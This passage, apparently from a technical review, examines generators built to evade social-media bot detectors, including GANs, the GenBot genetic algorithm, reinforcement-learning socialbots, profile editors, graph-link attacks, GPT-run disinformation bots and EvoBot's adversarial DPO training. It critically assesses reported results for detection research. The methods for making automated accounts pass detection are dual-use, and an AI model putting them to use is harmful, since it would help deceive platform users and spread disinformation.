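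Other details don't fit well with 99.3% accuracy either. Shukla and colleagues write that mode collapse, which set in around epoch 25, made D* classify every user as a bot. A detector that did so would be 29% accurate on their test set. Yet they chose to train for 50 epochs, well past the start of the collapse. They may have meant only D*'s classifications of generated records, since the generator was by then producing almost only bots. They also found that every method did worse on recently opened accounts, up to about the 35th percentile of age. If D* was 99.3% accurate, it can't have done much worse on these accounts, because its error rate on the newest 35% would be only 2% even if all its errors were there.

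The 99.3% figure could still be correct, but it is an outlier that needs replication. If the true starting point was nearer 90%, the supposed collapse would be smaller.

### One generator against several discriminators

To stop the mode collapse, Shukla and colleagues adopted a method from image generation. Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2018), in *Dropout-GAN*, reasoned that a generator collapses because it adapts too closely to one discriminator. They therefore trained a single generator against K discriminators and ignored a random selection of them at each step:

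min_G max_{D_1…D_K} Σ_k δ_k × (E[log D_k(x)] + E[log(1 − D_k(G(z)))])

The expression in brackets is the ordinary GAN objective for discriminator k. The switch δ_k is 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise. When it is 0, the generator gets no feedback from that discriminator. With five discriminators and d = 0.5, about 2.5 give feedback at each step on average. If all five drop out (a 1 in 32 chance), the method picks one at random. A record that exploits a quirk of one discriminator now does little to help the generator, because that discriminator may be absent at the next step and the others may not share the quirk.

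This worked on images. Mordido and colleagues measured the distance between generated and real images with a score that rises when whole kinds of image are missing. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best score fell from 104.2 with one discriminator to 95.8 with five permanent ones, and to 89.7 when each of the five was randomly left out half the time. Both the additional discriminators and the random selection therefore contributed to the improvement.

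Shukla and colleagues changed the method slightly. They selected discriminators once per epoch instead of at every step, and those left out did not train during that epoch. In the original method, discriminators that are left out keep training but give the generator no feedback.

The researchers also changed the task in this second experiment. The discriminators had to tell generated records from real ones, which included both humans and bots. Once the researchers had a working generator, they trained it further against D*, the detector from the first experiment, and named the best resulting generator G*.

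As evidence that the method had prevented mode collapse, Shukla and colleagues report that the losses of the generator and the discriminators stayed roughly balanced for 100 epochs. Balanced losses suggest stable training, but they don't measure variety. A generator that keeps switching between narrow types of record can also have balanced losses if the discriminators adapt late to each switch. Shukla and colleagues counted how many synthetic bots the first GAN produced per synthetic human, but they give no such count for G*.

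### The fall to 48%

Finally, they "repurposed" D* to tell real records from records made by G*. They repeated this for generators that had trained against one to ten discriminators:

| Discriminators that trained the generator | Accuracy of D* | Loss of D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 2.06 |
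| 7 | 0.481 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 0.481 | 1.27 |
| 9 | 0.481 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.481 | 6.53 |

The loss is the average penalty for D*'s outputs, and outputs close to the wrong label raise it most. An output of 0.5 for every record would give a loss of 0.69.

Shukla and colleagues conclude that the generator "is able to consistently confound" D* once it has trained against at least five discriminators. They also suggest that the generator may show what future bots will look like. The results support the conclusion about D* for the task of telling real from generated, but they don't show that bots made by G* would pass as people.

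The natural baseline for the 48% is the 98.1% in the same table, rather than the 99.3%, because the 48% and the 98.1% are both scores on the real-or-generated task. The drop from 98.1% is about as steep, but it isn't a drop in the ability to find bots.

A record that passes as real also doesn't necessarily pass as human, because more than a quarter of the labelled accounts in MGTAB are bots. If G* only copied those bots, its records would pass as real, but D* in its first role, as a bot detector, would detect them as often as the originals.

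### What the exact values suggest

The two recurring accuracies, 0.981028 and 0.481028, differ by 0.5 to six decimal places. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it allows a guess at what happened in the test.

Assume that half of the test records were generated. Shukla and colleagues don't give the mix, but equal halves are common in such tests. (Averaging the accuracy on real records with the accuracy on generated ones would have the same effect.) Let r be the share of real records that D* labelled "real", and g the share of generated records that it labelled "generated". Then

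accuracy = r/2 + g/2

If D* caught every generated record (g = 1), an accuracy of 0.981028 requires r = 2 × 0.981028 − 1 = 0.962056. If it caught none (g = 0), an accuracy of 0.481028 requires the same r, since 2 × 0.481028 = 0.962056. So the results fit a detector that classified 96.2% of real records correctly throughout, but caught all the generated records with two to four discriminators and none with five or more.

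This inference assumes that half of the records were real and half were generated. Other combinations could give the same accuracies, but they would require a different mix or a change in D*'s performance on the real records, and the difference of exactly 0.5 would be a coincidence. If fewer than half of the records were generated, even changing all of their labels couldn't lower the accuracy by 0.5.

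For the generator that trained against one discriminator, the accuracy was 0.615845, so the same formula gives g = 2 × 0.615845 − 0.962056, or about 0.27. D* caught roughly a quarter of that generator's records. One would expect this from a generator with some variety, whose records lie on both sides of D*'s cutoff.

In the other nine results, D* seems to have caught either every synthetic record or none. A varied population of synthetic accounts should include some that look more suspicious than others, so D* would catch a few even when the generator is good. The pattern suggests that each of these generators produced records so similar that they all got the same label, which means some mode collapse may have remained after the remedy.

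Comparing G* with a perfect imitation supports the same conclusion. D* labelled 3.8% of real records "generated". If G* had reproduced the real data exactly, D* would also have flagged 3.8% of the generated records, and its accuracy would have been (0.962 + 0.038)/2, or exactly 50%. On this reconstruction, D* flagged none of them, which puts its accuracy at 48.1%. Since the generated records passed as real more often than the real ones did, they probably came from a narrow region that D* reliably labelled real and lacked the unusual accounts that real data contain.

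With five to ten discriminators, D*'s accuracy stayed constant to six decimal places, but its loss ranged from 1.27 to 6.53. The generators therefore differed in their effect on D*, which was much more confidently wrong about some generators' records than about others'.

A generator could also produce varied records that all fall well inside the region that D* labels "real". Settling the question would require measuring variety directly, for example by comparing the typical distance between two generated records with that between two real ones.

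The 48% also depends on D*'s cutoff. Suppose D* gave every generated record a 90% chance of being real and nearly every real record 99%. With a cutoff of 50%, it would catch no generated records, yet its scores would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Shukla and colleagues report no AUC for this test, so their results can't rule this out.

### How did D* get its new task?

D* was trained to output "human" or "bot", but the new test required "real" or "generated". Shukla and colleagues don't explain how they converted one set of labels into the other, and the meaning of the 48% depends on that conversion.

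The table doesn't fit the idea that they read "human" as "real" and "bot" as "generated". D* would then have called most of the real bots "generated". With 746 humans and 304 bots among the real records, it would have classified only 71% of them correctly, and the two recurring accuracies would have been about 0.85 and 0.35.

It could come closer to matching if the real half of the test contained only human accounts. G* would then have got all its records past D* as human, which would support the claim of evasion much more strongly. However, Shukla and colleagues describe the real records in the second experiment as a mixture of humans and bots, and they don't mention switching to humans alone for the final test.

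The remaining possibility is that they retrained D* on the real-or-generated task. The results would then depend on which generated records D* learned from, and when. A detector that had just trained on the final generator's records would be unlikely to miss all of them, particularly if they were alike. So D* was probably fixed at that point, while the generator had trained against it, and a fixed detector is much easier to beat than one that keeps training.

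The size of the test set is unclear. No whole number of correct labels out of 1,050, or out of 2,100, gives an accuracy of 0.981028, so either the test set was a different size or the figure is an average over smaller batches.

### Features close to the human average

To find out what made G*'s records convincing, Shukla and colleagues also looked for features whose values in the generated data were within 5% of the average for human accounts. The counts of followers, accounts followed and likes stood out most, then the ratio of followers to accounts followed and account age. They infer that D* relies heavily on the three counts.

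This comparison is the only part of the second experiment that concerns resemblance to humans in particular, but it is weak evidence because a record can match the human average without looking like a typical human's. If nine people have 100 followers each and the tenth has 9,100, the average is 1,000, and none of them has close to that number. A generator whose records are all close to the human average would again have too little variety.

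The comparison also omits the averages for real bots. If bots and humans give a similar number of likes, as may well be the case, a generated record can match both averages at once. Among MGTAB's 20 profile features, the number of likes ranks 15th by information gain and the number of accounts followed ranks 8th, so neither is much help in separating bots from humans by itself. The follower count is more informative, ranking 4th.

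Being close to an average can even be a flaw for yes-or-no features, such as whether an account is verified, because the average is usually a fraction, which no account can have.

The researchers didn't report changing one feature at a time to see how often D*'s label changed, a test that could have shown which features D* relies on.

### Testing the generator with a new classifier

There is a standard way to check whether generated data really are hard to tell from real data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, recommend training a new classifier on the generator's output, instead of relying on a discriminator that took part in the generator's training. For G*, this classifier two-sample test would go as follows:

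1. Take equal numbers of generated records and real records that the generator never trained on.
2. Label them "real" and "generated", mix them, and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a new classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

If the two kinds of record have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing, so accuracy will be close to 50%. It will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test records. For 1,000 records this is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% would be evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the distributions differ.

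Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive how likely the test is to detect a real difference. With 1,000 test records, it would detect the difference about 94% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, but only about 35% of the time if it is 52%. An accuracy near 50% is therefore convincing only if the test set is large and the classifier can learn the difference.

The new classifier matters because, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out, the discriminator from the original training may have adapted too closely to particular flaws in the generator's earlier output. They trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces, then ran the test on 10,000 held-out examples. The new classifiers told real images from generated ones almost perfectly, even when the generated images looked good, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels.

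Synthetic accounts could easily contain similar traces, such as a fractional number of digits in a screen name. Detecting them would show that G* is imperfect, but not that its bots would be easy to catch on a platform, where such values can't occur. Lopez-Paz and Oquab dealt with a similar problem in the images by repeating the test on higher-level features from a network trained on natural photographs. For accounts, researchers could repeat the test after rounding every value to one that an account can have.

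The test can also reveal copying. A generator that only repeats records from its training data would fool many discriminators without having learned anything about bots in general. Its output should resemble the training accounts more closely than accounts it wasn't trained on, and testing it against each group separately would show the difference.

If the reconstruction above is right, a new classifier would probably recognise G*'s records easily, because it would only have to learn one narrow group of profiles. D* would then have scored 48% because it had never trained on that group. If the new classifier also scored near 50%, G* would be a much better imitator than the all-or-nothing results suggest.

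Neither outcome would show how many synthetic bots can pass as people. To measure that, researchers need to run D* in its original role on generated records known to be bots and count how many it classifies as human. Shukla and colleagues trained G* on humans and bots together and don't explain how a generated record gets its label. Without a reliable label, a record that D* classifies as human could be a bot that evaded detection or a good imitation of a human account that D* classified correctly.

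## Do other kinds of generator also get past detectors?

Several research teams have tested generators against detectors that try to tell bots from humans, and some of the detectors failed badly. Most failures involved a fixed detector that relied on data the generator had learned to control. Other detectors lost little accuracy, and one did slightly better on synthetic bots than on real ones.

### Imitating a group's actions

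In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) built GenBot, a generator that produces sequences of actions, without profiles or posts. They write an account's history as a string of letters, with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. The history of an account that tweeted twice, then replied, then retweeted is AACT.

The main detector in their experiment looks for long sequences that many accounts share. To measure similarity within a group, the researchers find the longest unbroken sequence that at least two accounts share, then the longest that at least three share, and so on up to the whole group. Take four invented accounts with six actions each:

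- AACTAA
- CAACTA
- TAACCA
- ATCCAT

The first two share the five-letter sequence AACTA. The first three share AAC, and all four share only single letters. The lengths 5, 3 and 1 form the group's similarity curve. The area under the curve, or similarity area, is (5 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 = 6. (Cresci and colleagues abbreviate it as AUC, but it is unrelated to the AUC of a detector.) Bots with a common program share long sequences, so their curve stays high and their similarity area is large.

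GenBot tries to give a group of synthetic accounts the same curve as a group of people. The target came from the last 2,000 actions of 3,474 human accounts. GenBot is a genetic algorithm, a method that makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate here is a whole group of accounts, and the population has 30 of them. The score to minimise is the distance between the human curve and the synthetic one:

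D = ½ × [Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) + Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k))]

Here p(k) and q(k) come from the human and synthetic curves at k accounts, and D is zero when the two match. Each generation has three steps:

1. Change a few letters at random (each has a 1 in 5,000 chance), with a preference for turning replies and retweets into tweets.
2. Swap accounts between groups. Then join the start of one account's string to part of another's, after reversing the second string.
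3. Join pairs of strings again, this time without reversing either.

After each step, a changed group replaces the old one only if its curve is closer to the human curve. After 20,000 generations, the synthetic accounts had a similarity area of 4,079, 3% more than the humans' 3,961. Earlier methods, which mostly reshuffled pieces of real people's strings, missed the human figure by 49% to 75%.

Cresci and colleagues then mixed synthetic bots with human accounts and ran three existing detectors on the mixture:

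| Detector | F1 score, ordinary spambots | F1 score, GenBot | Accuracy, ordinary spambots | Accuracy, GenBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared action sequences | 0.923 | 0.298 | 92.9% | 50.5% |
| Clustering of tweets | 0.435 | 0.480 | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| Statistical spam detector | not reported | not reported | not reported | 49.5% |

The first detector's recall fell from 86% to 21%, and the share of humans it flagged rose from zero to 20%. Because it flagged bots and humans at almost the same rate, its labels carried almost no information. The reported precision of 0.512 fits a test with equal numbers of bots and humans, so the detector's accuracy of 50.5% is close to guessing. This is a failure to tell bots from people, unlike the 48% that Shukla and colleagues reported.

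The other two results are harder to interpret. The clustering detector did slightly better on GenBot's bots, but it had performed poorly to begin with. Cresci and colleagues classify both detectors as based on the content of posts, but GenBot writes no posts, and they don't explain what content the detectors examined.

The first detector was an unusually easy target for GenBot. The generator never queried it, but it optimised the same similarity that the detector measures, using the dataset that supplied the humans in the test, and the detector didn't change in response. The starting population contained no real bots, although Cresci and colleagues describe the results as evolved versions of current bots. Every string began as 1,000 tweets followed by 500 replies and 500 retweets. The experiment therefore shows that a group with a human similarity curve can evade this detector, but not how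 an existing bot could come to behave that way.

GenBot's strings also had a flaw that a new detector could use. People favour some actions over others, while GenBot's accounts behaved erratically and with almost no regularity. Cresci and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which for three actions with shares p_A, p_C and p_T is

H = −(p_A log p_A + p_C log p_C + p_T log p_T) / log 3

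An account that only tweets has an entropy of 0, and one that tweets, replies and retweets equally often has an entropy of 1. With shares of 65%, 20% and 15%, the entropy is about 0.81. The human accounts averaged 0.8 and GenBot's averaged about 1. The flaw could persist because the algorithm's score measured only what accounts had in common, not whether any single account looked human.

Cresci and colleagues suggest adding entropy to existing detectors. They didn't build such a detector, so we don't know how many humans with varied habits it would flag by mistake. A future generator could also include entropy in its own score.

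### Learning to act without being caught

GenBot produces a finished history, but a real bot has to decide what to do next. In *Socialbots on Fire*, Thai Le, Long Tran-Thanh and Dongwon Lee trained bots to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour the ones that earn a reward.

Two agents control each bot. One chooses whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone. If the action involves another user, the second agent chooses which one, and that user may become a follower. The reward depends on how many people the bot could reach through its followers. A detector checks the account after every 20 actions, and the run ends if the detector labels the account a bot, so surviving longer brings more reward.

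The detector was a random forest with ten features, each a count or ratio of activity, such as replies per tweet. It was trained on nearly 15,000 accounts, half of them bots, and had an F1 score of almost 0.90 on other accounts from the same data. The detector stayed fixed throughout, and the bot had no access to its parameters or training data. The bot's only feedback was whether it had been detected. However, the first agent worked from a summary of the bot's own actions, which is close to the information the detector used.

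Le and colleagues trained the agents on artificial networks and tested them on 90 real news-sharing networks of up to 1,500 users. About 98% of the bots survived until they had gained every user as a follower, which took around 2,000 steps. When simpler rules were used to choose the followers, only 64% or 56% survived, depending on the rule, even though the trained first agent still chose the actions. Those rules targeted influential users immediately, while the trained second agent gathered ordinary followers first. In the simulation, influential users could require three interactions in a row, which disrupted the bot's pattern of activity.

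The 98% survival rate isn't comparable with the detector's F1 score of 0.90, because the simulation contained no human accounts for the detector to label. Le and colleagues also don't report a survival rate for a bot that wasn't trained against the detector. The detector ignored text and connections. They chose not to test their bots on Botometer, to limit the risk of misuse.

In the simulated network, bots gained followers by interacting with users, which was an important departure from reality. Jin and Liao (2025), in *Prevention Is Better than Cure*, checked this assumption against TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million Twitter accounts. They counted 153,763 cases of an ordinary user following a bot, and in 96,180 of them (63%) the bot had not interacted with that user. A bot in the real network might therefore need a different mix of actions, which could make it easier or harder to catch.

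Zeng, Peng and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Socialbots Modeling Based on Structural Information Principles*, kept the same basic problem, with a detector of 90% accuracy, and changed how the bot chooses followers. Their method sorts users into nested communities by minimising structural entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random walk along the network's links is. Without any communities, it is

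H = −Σ (d_v / V) log₂(d_v / V)

where d_v is the number of links that user v has and V is the sum of these numbers over all users. Grouping people who often interact makes the walk more predictable. From these groups, the method estimates how likely news from the bot is to reach each user.

On real networks where all types of interaction counted alike, these bots survived 81.1 steps on average, compared with 67.9 for the bots of Le and colleagues. The paper gives the improvement as 16.29%, but it is 19.5% relative to the earlier result. Both averages had standard deviations of more than 20 steps over five random seeds, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. In a longer test, survival rose from about 2,000 steps to 2,400.

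### Editing the profile

Jin and Liao also let a bot edit its profile. Their profile editor resembles a GAN, except that its generator is trained directly to lower the detector's human-or-bot score. It takes the account's current features and returns six new values: the lengths of the username, display name and description, the number of digits in the username, whether the picture is the default one, and whether the description contains a link.

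The bot has access to the detector's scores but not its internal workings, so a second neural network, the substitute detector, learns to reproduce those scores. The generator trains against this substitute, which provides gradients even when the real detector is a random forest, whose scores change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

The bot uses reinforcement learning to choose when to edit its profile and when to take other actions, such as posting, following an account or waiting a day. Jin and Liao ran 1,000 simulations in each setting, with a check every 10 steps for up to 500 steps. Bots acted either as fake accounts, which only had to survive, or as influencers, which also had to gain followers and views. In some settings, they limited the bot to preselected targets, mostly users with low bot scores, half of whom had to have followed a bot before.

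The two detectors were fixed models, both trained on TwiBot-22. One was a random forest with 145 features, and the other was BotRGCN, a graph neural network that also uses the text of tweets. Neither was strong to begin with: their F1 scores in cross-validation were 0.501 and 0.575, even though their accuracy was 84.9% and 79.7%.

The following table compares survival rates without and with the profile editor:

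| Role and targets | Random forest | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Fake account, no preselection | 81.8% → 94.0% | 85.9% → 60.0% |
| Fake account, preselected targets | 99.7% → 99.0% | 48.8% → 49.0% |
| Influencer, no preselection | 59.5% → 97.9% | 18.8% → 37.2% |
| Influencer, preselected targets | 98.6% → 84.2% | 60.0% → 34.1% |

The editor clearly helped in three of the eight comparisons, hurt in three and made almost no difference in two. Jin and Liao suggest that editing lowers the bot's score immediately but can do harm later, and that the agent never learned to refrain from editing. They also changed the weight on influence in two of the four influencer comparisons, so the editor may not account for the whole difference in those two.

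The random forest caught bots only at the first check, ten steps into the 500-step simulation. The 94% survival rate against it therefore reflects how a new account looks at that point. BotRGCN kept catching bots throughout the simulation.

Lowering the cutoff to catch more fake accounts would also have wrongly flagged more human accounts. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the random forest wrongly flagged 10.0% of human accounts. At 0.352, the lowest average score of any fake-account strategy, it would have flagged 21.5%. For BotRGCN, the corresponding cutoff was 0.028, which would have raised the share of wrongly flagged humans from 9.2% to 79.7%.

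The simulation did reveal one weakness that also appeared in real data. Bots that evaded the random forest tended to have very long descriptions, so Jin and Liao looked up the ten accounts with the longest descriptions in TwiBot-22. Eight belonged to sellers of web domains, and most of those eight had not been recognized as bots.

### Changing the connections around an account

Attacks can also target detectors that rely on an account's neighbours. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, combined generated accounts with reinforcement learning to attack six graph neural networks. Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data. It adds some noise to a normal user's feature vector and then removes it, producing a slightly altered copy. The researchers made 50 such copies and added 150 existing accounts to represent simpler bots. Agents then chose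 which links to add between these accounts and a set of target accounts.

The attacker could see the whole network, every account's features and some of the labels, but not the detectors. The agents therefore trained against a stand-in, a common type of graph neural network called a graph convolutional network (GCN). The six actual detectors stayed fixed, and one of them was also a GCN, so it resembled the stand-in.

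The largest effects were on the Cresci-15 dataset, where the attack increased the number of links by 15%. The accuracy of a detector called GAT fell from 91.96% to 48.22%, and that of the other five fell from 91.8–95.1% to 45.2–63.2%. Since 63.2% of the accounts in Cresci-15 are bots, none of the six did better than a program that labels every account a bot. These figures come from one random seed. Over five runs, the GCN averaged 65.4% with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, so the size of the fall varies considerably.

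On MGTAB, the same attack appeared to do very little. GAT's accuracy fell from 73.01% to 72.22%, and the largest fall was 6.6 points. Yang, Zeng and colleagues point out that MGTAB has 1.7 million links, so the added ones made up only 0.35% of the total. GAT's accuracy also had little room to fall, because 73.1% of MGTAB's accounts are human and GAT was no better than a program that labels every account human even before the attack.

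A larger version of MGTAB, with more accounts but far fewer links, gives a better test. Five detectors' accuracy fell from 82–84% to 71–72% on it, slightly below what that same program would score. The sixth, GraphSAGE, fell only from 86.5% to 84.6%. It uses a random sample of each account's neighbours, so it often skips the added links. Sampling helped little on Cresci-15, where the added links were a much larger share, and GraphSAGE fell to 56.6%.

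These tests measured accuracy on existing accounts whose surroundings the attack had changed. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that bots now pass as human, that humans now look like bots, or both. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) tested the added accounts. Its attack links a new account to an existing bot so that the detector misclassifies both. On Cresci-15, detectors caught as few as 0.06% of the new accounts.

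### Bots run by language models

A bot can be hard to detect even if it was never trained against a detector. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to run 1,000 bots in a simulated version of Reddit. They instructed the bots to spread disinformation about three news topics while also joining in ordinary discussions, and gave them profiles and activity levels based on statistics from real users. They combined the results with data from 1,907 human accounts in six news forums.

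The generator in this study never received a detector's score, but its designers knew which cues earlier detectors used and tried to disguise them. The detectors weren't fixed either. Qiao, Li and colleagues trained 11 detectors on part of the new dataset, so each had examples of these bots to learn from. They then tested the detectors on 291 other accounts:

| Type of detector | Accuracy | F1 score |
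|---|---|---|
| Four that use profile data and activity | 71.4–77.5% | 0.685–0.748 |
| Neural network that uses text only | 50.8% | 0.504 |
| Neural network that uses text and profile data | 67.6% | 0.305 |
| Five graph neural networks | 72.7–89.9% | 0.505–0.867 |

Labelling every account human would be about 66% accurate on this dataset. The text-only detector did worse than that, and the combined one did barely better. Training on examples of these bots hadn't enabled either detector to recognise their text. BotRGCN did best, with 89.9% accuracy, slightly higher than its 86.8% on TwiBot-20, a dataset of older bots.

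A flaw in the simulation helped BotRGCN detect bots. Qiao, Li and colleagues had collected the human activity beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but humans couldn't reply to bots. A graph detector could use the missing replies to identify the bots. When the researchers reversed the direction of randomly chosen links, performance fell, then recovered once more than half were reversed. The flaw is somewhat realistic, since links from humans to bots made up only 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total in comparable samples from three real datasets. If people start replying to fluent bots more often, missing replies will become less useful for detection.

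The researchers also gave the accounts' text to general-purpose language models and asked them to identify the bots. GPT-4 Turbo was 39.2% accurate with no examples and 70.8% accurate with five. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reduced the accuracy of detectors built on language models by up to 48 percentage points. A defence that combines several models kept about 86% accuracy under attack.

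### Comparing the attacks

These results use different measures, so they can't be ranked by size. A survival rate measures how many bots escape detection, but not how many humans the detector wrongly flags. BotSim has no score from before the attack, because the bots and the detectors' training data came from the same simulation.

The generator's knowledge also varied. GenBot had the similarity measure that its main target relied on, Jin and Liao's bots received exact scores, and the bots in *Socialbots on Fire* learned only whether they had been caught. A platform that publishes its bot scores therefore gives an attacker more to learn from than one that only removes accounts. All the detectors in the table were fixed except those in BotSim. (EvoBot, from *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025), faces a detector that keeps learning, which is the subject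 of the next section.)

| Study | Detector | What the generator or its designers knew | Fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues | Shared action sequences | The similarity measure and the human data | Yes | F1 score 0.923 → 0.298 |
| Cresci and colleagues | Clustering of tweets | Nothing specific to this detector | Yes | F1 score 0.435 → 0.480 |
| *Socialbots on Fire* | Random forest, 10 features | Whether the bot had been caught | Yes | 98% survive, against 56–64% with simpler follower choice |
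| Zeng and colleagues | Detector with 90% accuracy | Same basic setup as *Socialbots on Fire* | Yes | Survival 67.9 → 81.1 steps |
| Jin and Liao | Random forest, 145 features | Its scores and the dataset | Yes | Survival 81.8% → 94.0% with the editor (fake accounts, no preselection) |
| Jin and Liao | BotRGCN | Its scores and the dataset | Yes | Survival 85.9% → 60.0% with the editor (same setting) |
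| Yang, Zeng and colleagues | GAT on Cresci-15 | The network, features and some labels | Yes | Accuracy 91.96% → 48.22% |
| Yang, Zeng and colleagues | GraphSAGE on the larger MGTAB | The network, features and some labels | Yes | Accuracy 86.5% → 84.6% |
| Qiao, Li and colleagues | Text-only neural network | Cues that earlier detectors used | No | Accuracy 50.8%, no earlier score |
| Qiao, Li and colleagues | BotRGCN | Cues that earlier detectors used | No | Accuracy 89.9%, no earlier score |

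## Who gains when generator and detector keep learning from each other?

Most of the generators in the previous section trained against a fixed detector. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Fanqi Kong and colleagues trained a generator, EvoBot, and a detector in turn for four rounds. EvoBot became harder to catch, and the detector became better at finding bots in general. But each new detector did worse against that round's EvoBot than the previous detector had done against the previous EvoBot.

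### How EvoBot learns

EvoBot is a version of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open language model from Meta, that writes tweets for existing accounts. Kong and colleagues built it mainly as a realistic stand-in for people in social simulations, and they used a bot detector to push it towards human-like writing. They took 12 communities from the TwiBot-22 dataset, with 40,280 accounts in all, including 5,228 bots (13%). Another language model condensed each account's profile and past tweets into a short description. EvoBot receives the descriptions of an account and its neighbours, and writes several tweets to match.

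Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict what real people wrote:

L_SFT = −average of log π(T | S)

Here S is the prompt for a human account, T is a sample of that person's tweets, and π(T | S) is the probability that the model gives to those tweets. The loss falls as the real tweets become more probable. Each adversarial round then has five steps:

1. EvoBot writes two sets of tweets for each of 1,024 randomly chosen bot accounts.
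2. The detector estimates how likely the account is to be human with each set. The account's profile and connections stay the same.
3. The set with the higher estimate becomes the preferred one, and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. EvoBot's new tweets replace those of every bot in the dataset, and the researchers train a new classifier on the result.
5. The researchers adjust EvoBot to favour the preferred sets.

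The last step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss is

L_DPO = −average of log σ(β × [log(π_new(y_w) / π_old(y_w)) − log(π_new(y_l) / π_old(y_l))])

where y_w is the preferred set, y_l is the rejected set and π_old is EvoBot as it was before the update. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.2, controls how far the model moves from its old version. Before the update both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. If the update doubles the probability of the preferred set and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, σ(0.28) is about 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.56.

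SeqGAN turned the discriminator's score into a reward. Kong and colleagues avoided this because such rewards can be sparse and make training unstable. DPO uses only which of two sets of tweets scored higher, not by how much, so a set with a 3% chance of passing as human is preferred to one with a 2% chance.

The detector is a graph neural network that uses profiles, tweets and connections. It averages the outputs of all the classifiers trained so far, starting with one trained on the original data.

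### Four rounds of training

The F1 score of each detector against the EvoBot of the same round fell throughout, where round 0 pairs the original detector with an EvoBot that has had only fine-tuning:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.851 | 0.792 | 0.652 | 0.558 | 0.550 |

Kong and colleagues also tested all five detectors against all five EvoBots. The detectors' average F1 score fell from 0.770 against the first EvoBot to 0.452 against the last. Later detectors generally did better than earlier ones, though not in every pairing. The trends were similar when the researchers built EvoBot on Llama 3 instead.

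Both sides improved, but EvoBot improved faster. Kong and colleagues interpret the small change in the last round as a sign that the contest was settling down. One round with little change is weak evidence for that, and a fifth could have supported or contradicted it.

The order of training also affects these scores. In the published algorithm, the round 4 detector trains on tweets by the round 3 EvoBot, and the round 4 EvoBot trains on scores from the round 3 detector, so neither has trained against the other's latest version. But the detector changes less with each round because it averages the outputs of all its classifiers so far. The newest classifier contributes half of the detector's output after the first round but only a fifth after the fourth. By then, EvoBot has already trained against four of the five classifiers, which may explain part of the decline.

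On the original data, averaging all five classifiers did help, giving an F1 score of 0.561 compared with 0.457 for the newest classifier alone. The newest classifier had trained on data in which EvoBot's tweets replaced those of every bot, so it had never seen what the original bots wrote.

### How much the detector gained

Kong and colleagues report that four rounds of the generator and detector learning from each other raised the detector's F1 score on the original data from 0.424 to 0.561, and its accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. The starting F1 score is probably a copying error. Another table in the paper lists the same detector with the same accuracy on the same data, but an F1 score of 0.455. That table lists 0.424, with the same standard deviation, for a different graph network, GAT. If 0.455 is correct, the F1 gain is 0.106 instead of 0.137. The paper's random baseline is also odd, because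 its accuracy is 22.4% and coin flips would average 50%.

Bots also make up only about 15% of accounts in the average community, so a program that labels every account human would be about 85% accurate. The first detector did worse than that, and the final one did about four percentage points better.

The reported F1 scores must refer to bots, although the paper describes humans as the positive class. If 15% of accounts are bots and 82.7% of the labels are correct, correctly labelled humans make up at least 67.7% of all accounts, and the F1 score for humans would be at least about 0.89. The final score of 0.561 therefore measures how well the detector finds bots, which makes it moderate rather than poor.

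It is also unclear how much of the gain came from EvoBot's tweets. The final detector averages five classifiers, while the first uses only one, and averaging often improves accuracy by itself. Kong and colleagues didn't compare the final detector with an average of five classifiers trained only on the original data.

They did test the detector on other accounts. When they trained it on one community and tested it on all 12, the average F1 score rose from 0.314 to 0.359. On two outside datasets, the final detector beat the first but remained poor:

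| Dataset | Accuracy, first detector | Accuracy, final detector | F1 score, first detector | F1 score, final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 37.1% | 43.7% | 0.148 | 0.285 |
| TwiBot-20 | 49.8% | 52.5% | 0.237 | 0.343 |

Labelling every account in Cresci-15 a bot would be 63% accurate. Some of what the retrained detector learned carried over to other bots, but far too little to be useful on these datasets.

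### How much EvoBot gained

To compare EvoBot with other generators, Kong and colleagues used detectors that had trained only on the original data. They replaced the bots' tweets with text from each generator and measured how well the detectors found the bots:

| Source of the bots' tweets | F1 score, main detector | F1 score, GAT |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.584 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 without further training | 0.497 | 0.474 |
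| GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.407 |
| Original bots | 0.455 | 0.424 |
| EvoBot with one large adversarial round | 0.454 | 0.440 |
| EvoBot without fine-tuning on human tweets | 0.449 | 0.440 |
| EvoBot after four rounds | 0.393 | 0.355 |

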